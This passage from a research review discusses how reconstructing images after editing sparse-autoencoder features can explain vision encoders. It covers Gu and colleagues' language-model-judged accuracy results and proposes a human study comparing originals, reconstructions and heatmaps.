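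A heatmap can't separate two features that are active in the same place, such as one for the colour of a bird's tail and one for its shape, so Gu and colleagues change one feature and reconstruct the image. If *h* is the patch's vector, *z* is how active the feature is, and *w* is the feature's direction, the edited vector is

*h*′ = *h* + (*γ* − 1)*zw*

Setting *γ* to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 2 doubles it. If *z* is 3, the first subtracts 3*w* and the second adds 3*w*. Gu and colleagues make this change only in the patches where the feature is most active. They run the edited vectors through the rest of the encoder and use a decoder to make one picture with the feature turned down and another with it turned up. For one feature, the original photographs suggested pale tail feathers, a particular tail position or a bird in flight. Turning the feature up made the tail whiter,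 which suggested that the feature represents colour.

Any detail that the decoder adds whatever the feature's strength will appear in both pictures, so the viewer can ignore it.

To test the explanations, Gu and colleagues used 1,000 features for each combination of four image collections and two encoders. For each feature, they chose five pairs of new photographs that the encoder represented similarly overall but that differed greatly in how strongly they activated the feature. The judge had to choose the photograph with the higher activation. The judge was GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, so the study doesn't show directly what would help people. These are the results for the encoder DINOv3, where guessing would again score 50%:

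| Evidence given to the judge | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| High-activation photographs with heatmaps | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| The same plus reconstructions | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| High- and low-activation photographs | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| High, low and reconstructions | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

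Adding reconstructions to the high- and low-activation photographs improved accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven of the eight combinations of collection and encoder, all except ImageNet with DINOv3. Each result comes from 5,000 pairs, so a one-point gain in a single combination could easily be chance, but gains in seven of the eight are less likely to be.

In all eight combinations, adding low-activation photographs to the high-activation ones improved accuracy more than adding reconstructions did. On NABirds with DINOv3, for example, the low-activation photographs added 6.7 points and the reconstructions added 1.9. Borowski and colleagues also found that contrasting examples helped, and some of their participants said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions.

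The small gain from reconstructions may come partly from the extra pictures the judge received along with them, and two more photographs might have helped as much. The judge's instructions also mention heatmaps in the condition with high, low and reconstructed images, but not in the one with only high and low photographs. If the second condition had no heatmaps, they could explain part of the gain.

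But better reconstructions might help more. When Gu and colleagues ran the edited pictures back through the encoder, only 64.4% had changed the feature in the direction they were meant to illustrate.

Two smaller tests on NABirds compared ways for tools to present explanations. With high-activation photographs, the judge scored 70.6% when a coloured heatmap marked the active patches and 67.0% when outlines marked them. Outlines leave more of the photograph visible, but they don't show which of the marked patches are most active. In the other test, the judge scored 72.9% with all the pictures and 67.1% with only a one-sentence description written from them. A short description loses some of what the pictures show, even when the same model writes and reads it.

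### The original and the reconstruction together

No study with human participants appears to have compared the original alone, the reconstruction alone and the two side by side. Giulivi and colleagues recommend pairing their visualizations with Grad-CAM for purposes other than debugging, but they didn't test the pair. Borowski and colleagues left the combination of natural and synthetic images to future work. Gu and colleagues measured the effect of adding reconstructions to originals, but they used a language model as the judge and studied features instead of decisions. They also didn't test reconstructions alone.

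Giulivi and colleagues' figures suggest that people shown both pictures could predict about 67% of the 30 outputs if, on both the model's errors and its correct answers, they did as well as the better group in each case. The separate groups predicted 55% and 57%. To reach 67%, people would have to know when to trust the photograph and when to trust the reconstruction. A big difference between the two pictures might be a useful warning that the model is wrong, but a blurry reconstruction differs from the photograph even when the model is right.

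A proper test would randomly assign people to see the original photograph, the reconstruction or both, each with the same heatmap, or the photograph without a heatmap. It should include a realistic proportion of model errors and report people's accuracy separately for those errors and for the model's correct answers. Some questions should come without an explanation, to show whether people had learned anything general about the model. Ideally, the test would also ask people to name the cause of an error, then edit the photograph to see if they were right. A modest gain in prediction may still not change what people do, since the heatmaps in Adebayo and colleagues' study didn't lead people to reject flawed models.
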